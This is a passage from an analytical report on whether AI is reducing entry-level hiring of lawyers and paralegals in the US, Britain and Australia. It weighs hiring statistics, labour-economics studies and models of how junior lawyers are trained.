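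LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) uses the NALP figures, which show that the largest firms hired 538 fewer graduates than the year before. This doesn't show that the firms dismissed junior lawyers, since a firm can hire fewer graduates and still keep all its associates.

SurePoint's series doesn't show the same fall. The Am Law 200 hired 7,489 new graduates in 2022, 7,640 in 2023, 7,417 in 2024 and 7,426 in 2025. The two sources cover different firms, since SurePoint selects them by revenue and NALP groups them by number of lawyers. Mergers can also move firms between NALP's size groups. A graduate who works for a judge before joining a firm counts as a clerk in NALP's data and may appear in SurePoint's a year or two later. The one-year fall of 7.5% is therefore less certain than it looks, but neither source shows growth in graduate hiring since 2023.

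SurePoint's claim that 17% of graduates joined these firms should be treated with more caution. SurePoint divides the 7,426 hires by 42,723 graduates, while NALP counts 36,206 graduates and says its count includes nearly all of them. The two totals must cover different groups. With NALP's total, the share would be about 21%.

Lateral hires have risen for two years, and in 2025 they made up 51% of new associates at the Am Law 200. Whether this suggests that firms are replacing beginners with experienced lawyers depends on the starting year. Firms hired 8,941 lateral associates in 2022, 6,476 in 2023 and 7,852 in 2025, so the latest figure is 21% above 2023 but 12% below 2022. New graduates made up 46% of associate hires in 2022, 54% in 2023 and 49% in 2025. At midsize firms, which have less money for training, laterals were 62% of associate hires in 2025. LawFuel's *Harvey Comes Calling As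 BigLaw Associates Trade the Billable Hour* (2026) describes a slower second quarter for lateral moves in 2026, so the rise at large firms may be slowing.

### Summer classes as an early sign

Changes in hiring show up earlier in summer programmes, because nearly all summer associates get permanent offers. According to NALP, the average office had ten second-year students in its summer programme in 2022 and 2023, nine in 2024 and eight in 2025, the lowest since the pandemic summer of 2020. The 2025 students graduated in 2026, so Gray and Taylor expect large firms' hiring to fall again in the next annual count.

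The decline may have stopped after that. Firms made 0.4% more offers for summer 2026 than for summer 2025, and the share of offers that students accepted rose from 49% to a record 52%. If the offices in the survey are typical, these figures imply that students accepted about 6% to 7% more places. The summer 2026 students will graduate in 2027.

Fewer offices seem to be providing summer associate places. The median office made four offers for summer 2026, the lowest number on record, even though the total number of offers held steady. New York offices averaged 29 summer associates in 2025, more than three times the national average. A student outside the main legal centres could therefore find fewer openings even if the national total did not change.

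Some firms are expanding. Munger, Tolles & Olson, a Los Angeles law firm, described its 2026 summer programme as its largest ever, according to Law360 Pulse's *Munger Tolles To Expand Summer Associate Revamp In 2027*.

### Starting pay

The median starting salary in US law firms fell 3.1% to $155,000 for the class of 2025, its second fall in a row, mainly because a smaller share of the jobs were at the firms that pay most. Median pay rose or held steady in every size group except firms of 101 to 250 lawyers, where it fell. It ranged from $84,000 at firms with ten or fewer lawyers, where it rose 5%, to $225,000 at the largest firms.

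The median for all law graduates, including those outside law firms, instead rose 5.3% to a record $100,000. Few graduates earn close to the average of $128,412, because half of reported salaries are between $60,000 and $100,000 and another fifth are $225,000. NALP collected these figures before Milbank and other firms raised first-year pay to $235,000 in June 2026.

American firms have also raised pay for beginners in London. Peacock (2026), in *US firms bump City trainee pay to £75k*, names Kirkland & Ellis and Milbank among four firms paying trainees £75,000, and says the pay gap with British firms is widening. The best-paid starting jobs are paying more in both the United States and London, while the number of them in the United States is flat or falling.

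### Employment across the legal sector

The US legal sector had 1,237,200 jobs in May 2026, 7.6% more than five years earlier, according to a Reuters report quoted by TaxProf Blog (2026). It added another 5,100 in June, the largest monthly rise in more than two years (TaxProf Blog, *Continued Growth in Legal Sector*, 2026). September was the sixth straight month of growth (Law360, *Legal Sector Adds 2K Jobs, For 6th Straight Month Of Growth*). In October the sector added 2,400 jobs and reached another record (Law360, *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*).

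These figures make it very unlikely that AI has caused a large overall loss of legal jobs so far. They are almost useless for tracking entry-level hiring, because October's increase alone was more than four times the drop of 538 in graduate hires at the largest firms.

Month-to-month comparisons also need care. Headline figures are seasonally adjusted, meaning that statisticians have removed the usual ups and downs of the year. The unadjusted count fell from 1,241,400 in December 2025 to 1,230,800 in January 2026. Comparing the unadjusted December figure with the adjusted May figure would show a loss of about 4,000 jobs, even though employment was at a record high in May.

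### Paralegals, solicitors and trainees in Britain

The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports an analysis of British job adverts by Genie AI, a legal software company. The analysis found that paralegal listings on the job board Adzuna had fallen 61% since August 2023. Listings for legal secretaries fell 41% over the same period. Meanwhile, the number of practising solicitors in England and Wales rose 3.1% in the year to April 2026, to a record 176,440.

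Job adverts measure how many people employers are trying to hire, not how many they employ. Suppose a firm has 100 paralegals and replaces the 20 who leave each year. If only eight leave the next year, perhaps because other jobs are scarce, the firm's adverts fall by 60% while it still employs 100 paralegals. A 61% fall in listings therefore doesn't show how many paralegal jobs have been lost.

The fall over the past year is smaller, but the figure is more reliable. Paralegal vacancies dropped by about 21% on each of three job boards (Adzuna, Reed and LinkedIn), compared with a 7.1% drop in all UK vacancies. The headline's claim that AI caused the fall comes from Genie AI, which has a commercial interest in it.

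The growth in the number of solicitors doesn't show that beginners are finding places as easily as before. Many of the people who qualified in early 2026 signed their training contracts around 2022, before or soon after ChatGPT's release. The total can keep rising for years after firms start recruiting fewer trainees. The fall in paralegal adverts may be an earlier sign that beginners are finding it harder to get places, since paralegal work now counts towards qualifying as a solicitor.

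Trainee numbers at individual firms are easy to find but hard to generalise from. Scottish Legal News' *Thorntons welcomes record 23 trainees* reports the Scottish firm's largest ever intake, spread across eight offices. One firm's intake can't establish a trend in training contracts, and Scotland trains its solicitors separately from England and Wales.

### MinterEllison's graduate intake

Australia has the clearest case of a firm linking AI to fewer entry-level legal jobs. LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026) reports that MinterEllison cut its yearly graduate intake from more than 100 to 72, and presents AI as the whole explanation. But Neely's *Legal AI raises US$550m as firms cut graduate intakes* (2026) says the firm told the Australian Financial Review that AI was part of the reason. AI therefore probably accounts for fewer than the roughly 30 places cut.

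### Which jobs firms have cut

At the other large firms that have cited AI for job cuts, the cuts affected support staff. Clifford Chance cut 50 London posts from support departments with 550 people, and another 35 roles there were due to change, according to Legal IT Insider's *Clifford Chance to cut around 10% of business services roles in London* (2025). The firm declined to comment on AI's reported role when Legal Cheek covered the cuts in *AI reportedly to blame* (2025).

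Baker McKenzie more openly linked its job cuts to AI. Global Legal Post's *Baker McKenzie cites AI as it prepares to cut business services roles* quotes a spokesperson who named the firm's use of AI as part of a review of how it works. The cuts affect research, marketing and secretarial staff. Legal Cheek's *Baker McKenzie to cut business services roles as AI use grows* (2026) puts the number at roughly 600, or just under 10% of the firm's business services staff worldwide, but the firm has not confirmed it. Of the affected groups, the research staff probably do the work most similar to that of junior lawyers.

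K&L Gates announced in July 2026 that it would cut about 10% of its support staff. The firm's managing partner, Stacy Ackermann, attributed the decision to a review of the firm's structure (Winter, 2026, *K&L Gates to axe 10% of support staff*). Counting these cuts as caused by AI would require other evidence.

Some firms have cut lawyers' jobs. Global Legal Post's *Clifford Chance to cut back office roles as AI use takes hold* lists several examples from 2025, including a redundancy consultation at DWF that covered more than 100 lawyers and staff, and 15 roles in CMS's London real estate practice. It gives these as examples of redundancies in general. The same list includes an 8% cut in business services roles at BCLP, which cited the need to streamline its operations and changes in what clients wanted.

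Weil, Gotshal & Manges made the largest recent announcement of law-firm layoffs in November 2026, when it gave notice that it would lay off 888 employees in New York. Another 107 in California are also losing their jobs. *Weil Gotshal gives notice of intent to lay off nearly 1K employees* (Li, 2026) explains that the firm is dissolving after a series of partner departures and failed merger talks. The layoffs have nothing to do with AI, so estimates of automation's effect should exclude them. The total also overstates job losses, because hundreds of the firm's lawyers have already found jobs elsewhere, many at former rivals.

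A list of layoffs also misses the way firms usually reduce their junior ranks, which is by making fewer offers to students as junior lawyers leave. SurePoint found that about half of the graduates who joined Am Law 200 firms between 2015 and 2022 were still there three years later. A firm could therefore shrink its junior ranks considerably within a few years by hiring fewer graduates, without dismissing anyone.

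### New jobs that don't go to new graduates

Law firms are also creating jobs that new law graduates may not be able to fill. In September 2026, Cooley was recruiting for 14 technology posts at a subsidiary that builds AI tools, according to LawFuel, and Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins and other large firms were looking for similar staff. New staff employed directly by these firms add to total legal employment just as first-year associates would.

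AI companies are also hiring lawyers, but mostly experienced ones. They recruited 46 lawyers from Am Law 200 firms in the first half of 2026, with Harvey hiring the most. At that pace they would hire about 90 a year, compared with the more than 7,400 graduates who join those firms.

A law firm can grow quickly without hiring beginners. Pierson Ferdinand, which opened in January 2024, has no associates and uses AI platforms such as Harvey for much of the work associates would otherwise do. It had 300 partners by September 2026, according to Artificial Lawyer's *‘Zero Associates’ Firm Pierson Ferdinand Hits 300 Partners* (2026). All 300 would count as growth in a survey of lawyers at new firms, though none was an entry-level hire.

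## Separating the effect of AI from other causes

US law firms' hiring of new graduates has been flat or falling since 2023, and AI is one of at least six possible causes. So far, causes that predate AI explain the hiring record at least as well as AI does, partly because large firms chose most of their 2025 graduates two years earlier, when AI tools could do much less legal work.

### What each cause predicts

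Law firms hired heavily in 2021, when work surged after the first year of the pandemic. If the end of that boom explains the weakness in graduate hiring, hiring should fall to about its earlier level and then settle. Artificial Lawyer's *New Associate Hiring is Flat* (2026) treats 2021 as an outlier, and the number of graduates joining the 200 highest-grossing firms has barely changed since 2022. But LSAC, which runs the US law school admission test, reports that average summer classes at the largest firms in 2025 were the smallest since 2012, smaller than the end of a boom would predict. The total number of summer associates who received permanent offers fell less sharply, to its lowest level since 2021.

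Interest rates are a second possible cause. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, and expensive borrowing discourages takeovers and property deals. If rates were the cause, hiring should have fallen at every level, especially for deal work, and recovered once rates fell. The timing fits well. Firms recruited most of the class of 2025 in 2023, when rates peaked, and summer offers stopped falling in 2025, after the Federal Reserve had started cutting. Lateral hiring at the 200 firms fell 28% in 2023 and then partly recovered, as one would expect if firms hire experienced lawyers as soon as work returns. NALP's main findings don't separate deal work from litigation, so they can't confirm that hiring fell more for deal work.

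The federal hiring freeze of January 2025 should have reduced government jobs without affecting large firms, which had already chosen their recruits. It did reduce federal jobs, by about 400, but from an unusually high level. Gray and Taylor counted 1,099 such jobs for the class of 2024, excluding clerkships, compared with between 914 and 1,030 for the six previous classes. Posts in honors programmes, through which federal agencies recruit new graduates, fell from 317 to 50 after agencies withdrew almost all their offers. Public interest organisations also hired less, because many lost federal funding. The federal government and public interest organisations together account for about a third of the 2,716 jobs lost between the classes of 2024 and 2025.

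The federal hiring freeze may have added a few jobs at law firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Hiring Freeze Has Agencies Ditching Law School Recruiting* describes a hiring partner at the large firm Morgan Lewis who was finding places for students whose government offers had been withdrawn.

Clients' refusal to pay for beginners could explain the recent weakness in graduate hiring only if that refusal has grown recently. If it were the cause, firms would hire fewer graduates even while their revenue grew, and the trend would have started before language models. Both are true of the 200 largest firms. But some clients were already refusing to pay for new lawyers in 2011, and the largest firms then expanded their graduate hiring for a decade.

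If firms prefer lateral hires, experienced lawyers should make up a growing share of new associates. Above the Law cites a report by Citigroup and Hildebrandt Consulting in which most firms planned to favour experienced associates over graduates through 2027. The lateral share did rise after 2023, but it was higher in 2022, before firms had language models. A preference for laterals is also an incomplete explanation, because firms might prefer them in order to save on training or satisfy clients, or because software can do a beginner's work.

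If AI is reducing junior hiring, the decline should be largest in routine work and at firms that adopted AI early, and it should grow as the tools improve. So far the timing has been the reverse, because average summer classes shrank in 2024 and 2025, which firms had recruited for when the tools were much weaker. The number of offers then held steady in 2025 as the tools improved. AI could still have caused the earlier decline if firms cut hiring in expectation of what it would do.

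### The recruitment lag

Law firms make offers well before new lawyers start work, so yearly job counts are a poor guide to the effect of recent technology. Firms chose most of the class of 2025 in the summer of 2023, while researchers were running the first randomised trial of GPT-4 on legal tasks. The table assumes that firms recruited in 2026 on the same calendar as in 2025 and that NALP keeps its publication schedule.

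| Graduating class | Most offers made | Summer job | AI tools at the time of the offers | NALP's job count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | GPT-4, released that spring | August 2026 |
| 2026 | 2024 | 2025 | GPT-4 and similar models | 2027 |
| 2027 | First half of 2025 | 2026 | Early reasoning models and legal research tools | 2028 |
| 2028 | First half of 2026 | 2027 | Agents that draft whole due diligence reports | 2029 |

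A firm that adopted AI in early 2025 could have made slightly fewer offers to the class of 2027. Most firms would have needed several months to learn how much junior time the tools saved, and by then they had made most of their offers. The class of 2028 should therefore be the first to fully show the effect of tools adopted in 2025. The earliest sign will be the number of offers for summer 2027, which NALP should publish around January 2027.

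According to Gray and Taylor, both classes are larger than the class of 2025, so the number of jobs will be a safer guide than the employment rate.

Some firms now commit even earlier. National Jurist's *NALP report* describes "jumbo offers", which cover the summers after both the first and second years of law school. One in ten offices with programmes for first-year students made at least one such offer. But firms can still react faster than the table implies by withholding permanent offers at the end of the summer, delaying start dates or not replacing associates who leave. Paralegals usually start work soon after a firm advertises the job, so new software should affect paralegal vacancies years before it affects graduate hiring.

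### Comparing occupations

Economists look for an effect of AI by comparing jobs it could largely do with jobs it could not. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used records from the payroll company ADP to follow firms with a combined 3.5 to 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

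Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had.

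ADP's data include lawyers and paralegals, but the study gives no separate result for either. The 19% figure is also a poor guide to new lawyers' employment, since most American law graduates are at least 25 when they start work. Estimates for ages 26 to 30 are more relevant. Lawyers are in the second most exposed group, along with sales managers and financial analysts, and paralegals are in the most exposed. The table compares employment growth in these groups with growth in the least exposed group, using firms with continuous records since 2018.

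| Adjusted for | Paralegals' group, ages 22–25 | Lawyers' group, ages 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −6.4 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −6.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −8.0 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −6.6 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.8 |

With all three adjustments, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Adjusting for education makes the largest difference for the younger group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge taught in formal education. But the pandemic could also have harmed students' education in ways that made employers less willing to hire them.

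The jobs most exposed to AI had boomed early in the pandemic. Young people's employment in them, relative to the least exposed jobs, has fallen about 30 percentage points since mid-2020, but about 13 of those points only reversed the boom. Across all sectors, national survey data for 2022 to 2024 show a much smaller gap than ADP's data, but they show a similar one in professional, information and financial services, the broad sector that includes law firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

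### The case for a normal downturn

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the decline began too early for AI to be the main cause. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They analysed 238 million US job adverts from September 2019 to August 2025 and found that adverts for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Junior and senior adverts then fell roughly in parallel, and junior ones stabilised sooner. If AI were replacing beginners, junior adverts should have fallen further than senior ones.

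They explain this by the rise in interest rates and the way workers move between age groups. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers stop hiring for a year without dismissing anyone. The 22- to 25-year-old group loses its oldest workers as they turn 26, and no new 22-year-olds replace them. The group shrinks by a quarter, while other age groups hold steady because younger workers move up into them. A general hiring freeze can therefore look like a job loss specific to young workers.

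Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, and that adjusting for sensitivity to rates hardly changes it. They also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where many people start work before 22. Iscenko and Curto Millet's ageing argument doesn't apply to NALP's and SurePoint's figures, which count people as firms hire them. Law firms' junior and lateral hiring also don't move in parallel, but the recruitment lag alone would be enough to cause that.

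### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't

A study of individual firms can test whether junior hiring falls where employers use AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) used online résumés and job adverts from 281,111 US firms. It counted a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025.

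Junior employment followed the same trend at firms that adopted AI and at other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, by about 9% relative to the other firms after six quarters, while senior employment stayed on trend. Slower hiring explains most of the fall. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' job adverts for junior roles, but not in those for senior roles. This is more direct evidence of displacement than a comparison of occupations.

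The fall in junior hiring began in early 2023, before most of these firms had advertised for AI staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to take over the work soon, and because hiring more slowly was cheaper than laying people off later, but they couldn't test this directly. This is plausible for law firms, which have to guess two years ahead how much work a graduate will have. If firms overestimated what AI would do by then, hiring could recover.

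Adopters were also larger than other firms, averaging 546 employees compared with 108, and many were in technology. Hosseini and Lichtinger adjusted for trends in each broad industry and found no sign that juniors at adopters were more sensitive to interest rates. However, their industry categories combine law with accounting, consulting and engineering, so the 9% is not an estimate for law firms.

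Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, dealt better with differences between firms. They studied GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 large companies that already used GitHub's software. Each company had regular contract reviews with GitHub, on a schedule set before Copilot's business version came out in January 2023. Buying a new tool was easier during a review, so the timing of reviews led some companies to adopt Copilot earlier for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

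A year after a review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs. Average hiring of technical staff fell from about 55 people a quarter to 51. Only some companies adopted Copilot because of the review, so the effect on those companies must be several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring at these companies fell 29% and hiring of junior software engineers fell about 40%. Hiring of experienced software engineers did not fall. Review dates had no effect on accountant hiring, which suggests that general budget cuts were not responsible.

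The study also partly supports the explanation that hiring fell because of a normal downturn. Wider economic conditions explained at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022. Companies that adopted Copilot were already hiring faster before they adopted it, so simply comparing them with other companies could hide a real loss of junior jobs. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but the result is not favorable to Copilot on junior jobs.

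### Early displacement or a normal cycle in law

Based on these studies, AI is probably already reducing some junior hiring outside law, especially in programming. None of them measures the effect on lawyers separately, and the findings for programmers may not apply to lawyers. Companies can test new code automatically, but a partner has to read a brief to check it. Software companies also don't normally recruit beginners two years ahead, as law firms often do.

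James Leipold, a former head of NALP, is among those who see an early effect of AI in law. In *The Job Market for New Law Grads*, he blames uncertainty about generative AI for a significant contraction in large firms' recruiting. His judgment is informed, but he gives no evidence that separates AI from other worries. Gray and Taylor leave open whether the decline is a temporary correction or a structural change driven partly by AI. They see a possible sign of structural change in the share of employed graduates who took business jobs, which is the lowest since the class of 1989. That sign is weak because graduates tend to pass up business jobs when they can work as lawyers, and a record share of the class of 2025 were able to work as lawyers.

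In TaxProf Blog's *AI Is Not Yet Disrupting the Robust Job Market*, the law professor Derek Muller points out that firms pay large sums to secure students who won't start for 30 months, which would make little sense if the firms expected AI to replace them. But competition for the strongest students can push up these payments even while the total number of places shrinks.

The evidence so far favors a normal hiring cycle over AI as the explanation for the decline in graduate hiring at large US firms. The decline came early, and offers stopped falling as AI improved. The evidence is less reassuring for paralegals, because paralegal vacancies in Britain have fallen much faster than vacancies in general.

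### Taking a firm's word for it

A firm's statement that AI caused job cuts is not proof, though it is often treated as such. Blaming AI can make a firm look modern when the real cause is weak demand, while denying that AI played a role can avoid alarming students and staff. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, mention executives who have linked AI to fewer white-collar jobs, but caution against treating these accounts as systematic evidence.

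MinterEllison's cut of almost a third in its intake is easier to judge when compared with the cuts at the four large Australian firms that denied AI was responsible. If those four had cut their intakes by 15% on average, a cause common to all five firms, such as a weak market, could account for about half of MinterEllison's cut. But if the other four also used AI and preferred not to admit its effect, the comparison would understate AI's role.

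News articles that make this mistake typically quote a spokesperson but give no figures for similar firms. The firm's earlier intakes also matter, since a cut after an unusually large class may only return hiring to normal.

### A test for law firms

The best test would compare junior hiring at law firms that adopted AI early with hiring at similar firms that adopted it late. Suppose firms in both groups used to hire an average of 50 graduates each, and early adopters now hire 42 while late adopters hire 47. Hiring would have fallen 16% at early adopters and 6% at late adopters, so AI would account for about ten percentage points of the early adopters' decline if the two groups differed in no other way.

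Law firms don't usually adopt AI at random. A firm might buy it because it is growing, or because it already plans to cut costs. Raymond and Dillon's method of using contract renewal dates could help, since law firms buy research databases and other software on contracts that come up for renewal. If a vendor offered its AI tools at renewal, and firms had fixed their renewal dates before those tools existed, which firms adopted early and which adopted late would be almost random.

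Researchers would need each firm's software renewal dates, records of how much its lawyers used the AI tools, and counts of summer offers, graduate starts, lateral hires and departures in each practice group. The counts would need to run from several years before adoption until at least the class of 2028. Much of this information exists but is split between software vendors, NALP, SurePoint and the firms themselves. If AI is reducing junior hiring, the drop should be largest in groups with a lot of routine work, such as due diligence.

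Counts of graduates would still not show changes in the work juniors do. Wang and colleagues analysed 9.4 million US job adverts and found that from late 2023, changes in the tasks within similar jobs explained about 39% of the decline in advertised work that AI could do. A law firm might likewise hire the same number of associates but give them different work. Time records for each year of associates would show this.

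Two hundred firms may be enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. If the size of a typical firm's graduate class varies by about 25% for reasons unrelated to AI, comparing 100 early adopters with 100 late ones would give a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A fall of 40%, like the one among junior software engineers, would be obvious, but a fall of 5% could easily be due to chance.

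The test would also miss work that clients take in-house with the help of AI, because early and late adopters alike would lose it. To measure that loss, researchers would need to know when clients adopted AI and how much they spent on each kind of outside legal work.

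## How new lawyers learn when routine work is automated

Law firms hire beginners both for the work they can do now and because some of them will become experienced lawyers. Routine work has paid for much of their training. If software takes over that work, the training will need another source of money, and beginners will have to learn in other ways.

### The training bargain

New associates usually can't pay a firm for years of training, and banks won't lend them the money because skills can't be repossessed. Instead, associates fund their training by doing routine work for less than clients pay the firm for it, and experienced lawyers correct that work. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano says a firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour.

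The economist Gary Becker explained that firms hesitate to pay for training in skills that are useful to any employer because a competitor can hire the worker afterward. If a new associate's work covers the cost of training as it happens, the firm loses little when the associate leaves.

The lower-ranked firm in the earlier salary example collects about $334 for each hour an associate bills and spends $300,000 a year on the associate's salary and other costs, not including teaching. Suppose senior lawyers spend 200 hours a year explaining and correcting a first-year's work, and could have earned the firm $600 for each of those hours. Teaching then costs the firm $120,000 a year in lost revenue, and the associate must bill about 1,260 hours a year for the firm to break even.

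| Cut in billable hours | Hours billed | Revenue collected | Cost, including teaching | Left for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | $601,000 | $420,000 | $181,000 |
| A quarter | 1,350 | $451,000 | $420,000 | $31,000 |
| A third | 1,200 | $401,000 | $420,000 | −$19,000 |
| Half | 900 | $300,000 | $420,000 | −$120,000 |

The speed trials suggested that software could save a fifth to a quarter of a new associate's hours. With that reduction, the first-year in the example still covers the cost of training, but only just. At a top-paying firm, a first-year can lose about 45% of their hours before the firm loses money, even if teaching costs the firm $300,000 a year. Both results assume that the firm finds no other paid work to fill the time.

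A firm could accept a loss on a new lawyer's first year if it expected to recover the money later. Suppose it loses $120,000 that year, and by the third year the lawyer brings in $200,000 more than they cost. A competitor that spent nothing on training can offer the lawyer a $150,000 raise and still gain $50,000. If the first firm matches the offer, it keeps $50,000 that year, less than half of what it lost. About half of the graduates who join the largest firms leave within three years, so each one who stays has to bring in enough to cover the losses on two.

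### Garicano and Rayo's floor and ceiling

Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, model a career in which a junior does menial work in exchange for training, because they have no money to pay for it in advance and can't make a binding promise to pay later. In the model, AI means a beginner must know more before they can do useful work that software can't, but it also lets a fully trained person produce more.

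Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) applies the model to a law firm. With less menial work to do, associates start on more advanced tasks and finish their training sooner, which leaves the partners less time to profit from them. But trained associates can do and bill more than before. According to Rayo, the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

In Garicano and Rayo's model, the effect of AI on the profitability of training depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, the model guarantees that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Suppose a trained associate produces work worth $900 an hour and a novice who barely outperforms the software produces work worth $300. The ratio is 3, so the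 guarantee holds. If better software raises these values to $1,000 and $500, the ratio falls to 2. Training may still be as profitable as before, but the model no longer guarantees it.

A simplified version of the model explains why the threshold is *e*. Suppose a trained lawyer produces *Y* a year, and an associate can leave at any time and earn the full value of what they already know how to do. The firm keeps the associate by teaching gradually, so that there is always enough left to learn. The fastest the associate's output can then grow is the rate *r* at which both sides discount future income. If training lasts *T* years, the associate starts at an output of *Y*·e^(−*rT*), and the present value of everything they produce for the firm is

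*T* × *Y*·e^(−*rT*)

This is largest when *T* is 1 ÷ *r*, which is five years at a discount rate of 20%. The associate then starts at *Y* ÷ *e*, about 37% of a trained lawyer's output. The firm gains by teaching a beginner at least that much immediately, so software that can do only work below that level doesn't replace anything the firm relied on.

The simplified version assumes that associates earn nothing during training, but a first-year associate can earn $235,000. This high pay makes the bargain more fragile because it leaves the firm less margin to recover its costs.

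### Who teaches the beginners

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which everyone works first as a novice and then as an expert. Machines do some routine tasks better than novices can, and novices do the rest. Each expert who produces anything needs more than one novice, and each novice becomes as skilled as the expert they worked for. Novices compete to work for the best experts by accepting lower pay, but pay can't fall below zero. Because the best experts each train several successors and the weakest train none, skill rises from one generation to the next.

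In this model, better automation raises output at once but can slow later growth, even if every novice still has a job. The best experts need fewer novices, so some novices work for weaker experts and learn less. In Ide's illustration, automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. By the model's formula, output immediately rises by 68%, but growth per generation drops from 30% to 10%. After three generations, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the improved automation. These values are not estimates for any profession.

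The number of graduate jobs in law could therefore hold steady while training got worse, if graduates moved away from the firms with the best teachers. Ide acknowledges that there is little systematic evidence that AI is causing such moves. But related research suggests that colleagues affect how well beginners learn. In one study Ide cites, younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

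Two changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. If automation frees enough of the best experts' time, they can take on more projects and train more novices in total. And if novices learned nothing from the automated tasks, automating them doesn't reduce learning. The model also assumes that the most productive experts pass on the most skill, but a very profitable partner may have little time to teach.

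### A trial of learning with AI

Only one study has directly tested the fear that AI stops beginners in law from learning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial at the University of Minnesota, with roughly 100 law students in their second or third year. They expected that students who used AI to understand legal materials would do worse once they had to work without it.

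The students worked on an unfamiliar question about restrictions that stay attached to goods after a sale. The time limits come from Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the paper.

| Task | Time limit | Group with early AI access | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo combining five sources into one legal rule | 75 minutes | AI | No AI |
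| Six multiple-choice questions, without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Memo applying the rule to new facts | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revision of the second memo | 20 minutes | AI | AI |

The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Students in the first group were told to upload the sources, ask for a synthesis, and then check it against the originals and ask follow-up questions.

In the University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, participants who used AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better than the comparison group's. They did no worse on the multiple-choice questions. They also did better on the second memo, when nobody had AI, although the researchers had predicted they would do worse.

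Schwarcz, one of the four researchers, said on the American Arbitration Association's podcast that after adjusting for the quality of the first memo, they found no remaining advantage from AI on the second. He concludes that AI had helped students understand the rule, and that this understanding carried over. But students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so some may just have had better notes. The multiple-choice questions avoid that problem, but on those the researchers report only that AI did no harm.

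A reader of Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that the comparison group had too little time to absorb the materials. Schwarcz replied that the sources were only 12 pages long, that the researchers had tested the time limit in advance, and that the comparison group used an average of 69 of its 75 minutes. That average doesn't show whether the students had enough time, because students who ran short would also have used nearly all of it. The researchers don't know how long anyone spent reading.

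When students revised their memos with AI in the final task, the weaker memos improved, but the stronger ones tended to get worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted changes that made their wording less precise. Chance may also explain part of the pattern, since a memo that got a high grade partly through luck will tend to score lower the next time. There was no comparison group that revised without AI.

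The experiment took about three hours and its participants had completed at least a year of law school, so it can't show what happens to someone who uses AI every day for years. Schwarcz still considers the loss of long-term skills a major risk, and bans AI in his first-year courses. He wants students to learn to question an argument themselves before they use AI in their second and third years. Law firms could test the long-term effects better by following new associates for several years, having some of them do certain tasks without AI, and then comparing how well both groups work without it.

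### What lawyers believe about juniors

Most lawyers worry about the harm that the trial did not find. LexisNexis' *The mentorship gap* reports a survey of 873 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland in December 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 72% were concerned that juniors who use AI will struggle to develop legal reasoning and argumentation, and 69% worried about juniors' ability to verify information and check sources. Only 2% said that AI mainly strengthens learning.

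These are opinions about juniors, not measurements of their skills. The word "mainly" may have kept people who think AI both helps and harms learning out of the 2%. LexisNexis also sells a legal AI tool with linked citations, which its report recommends as part of the solution.

In the same survey, 51% of juniors worried about relying too much on AI, compared with 45% of legal leaders. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Law Student Pulse Survey* (2026) found that students increasingly worry that AI will take away the entry-level work that teaches them basic skills. Employers still expect new lawyers to arrive with some of those skills. According to ABA Journal's *New lawyers are expected to be AI savvy, new study shows*, 76% of attorneys in a Bloomberg Law survey expected graduates to be able to check citations in AI-generated material.

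The partners who would teach juniors to work with AI may need training themselves. In Law360's *AI Set To Transform Junior Lawyer Roles, Survey Finds* (2026), 74% of the law firms surveyed named partners as the group least prepared to use AI.

### Did repetitive work teach judgment?

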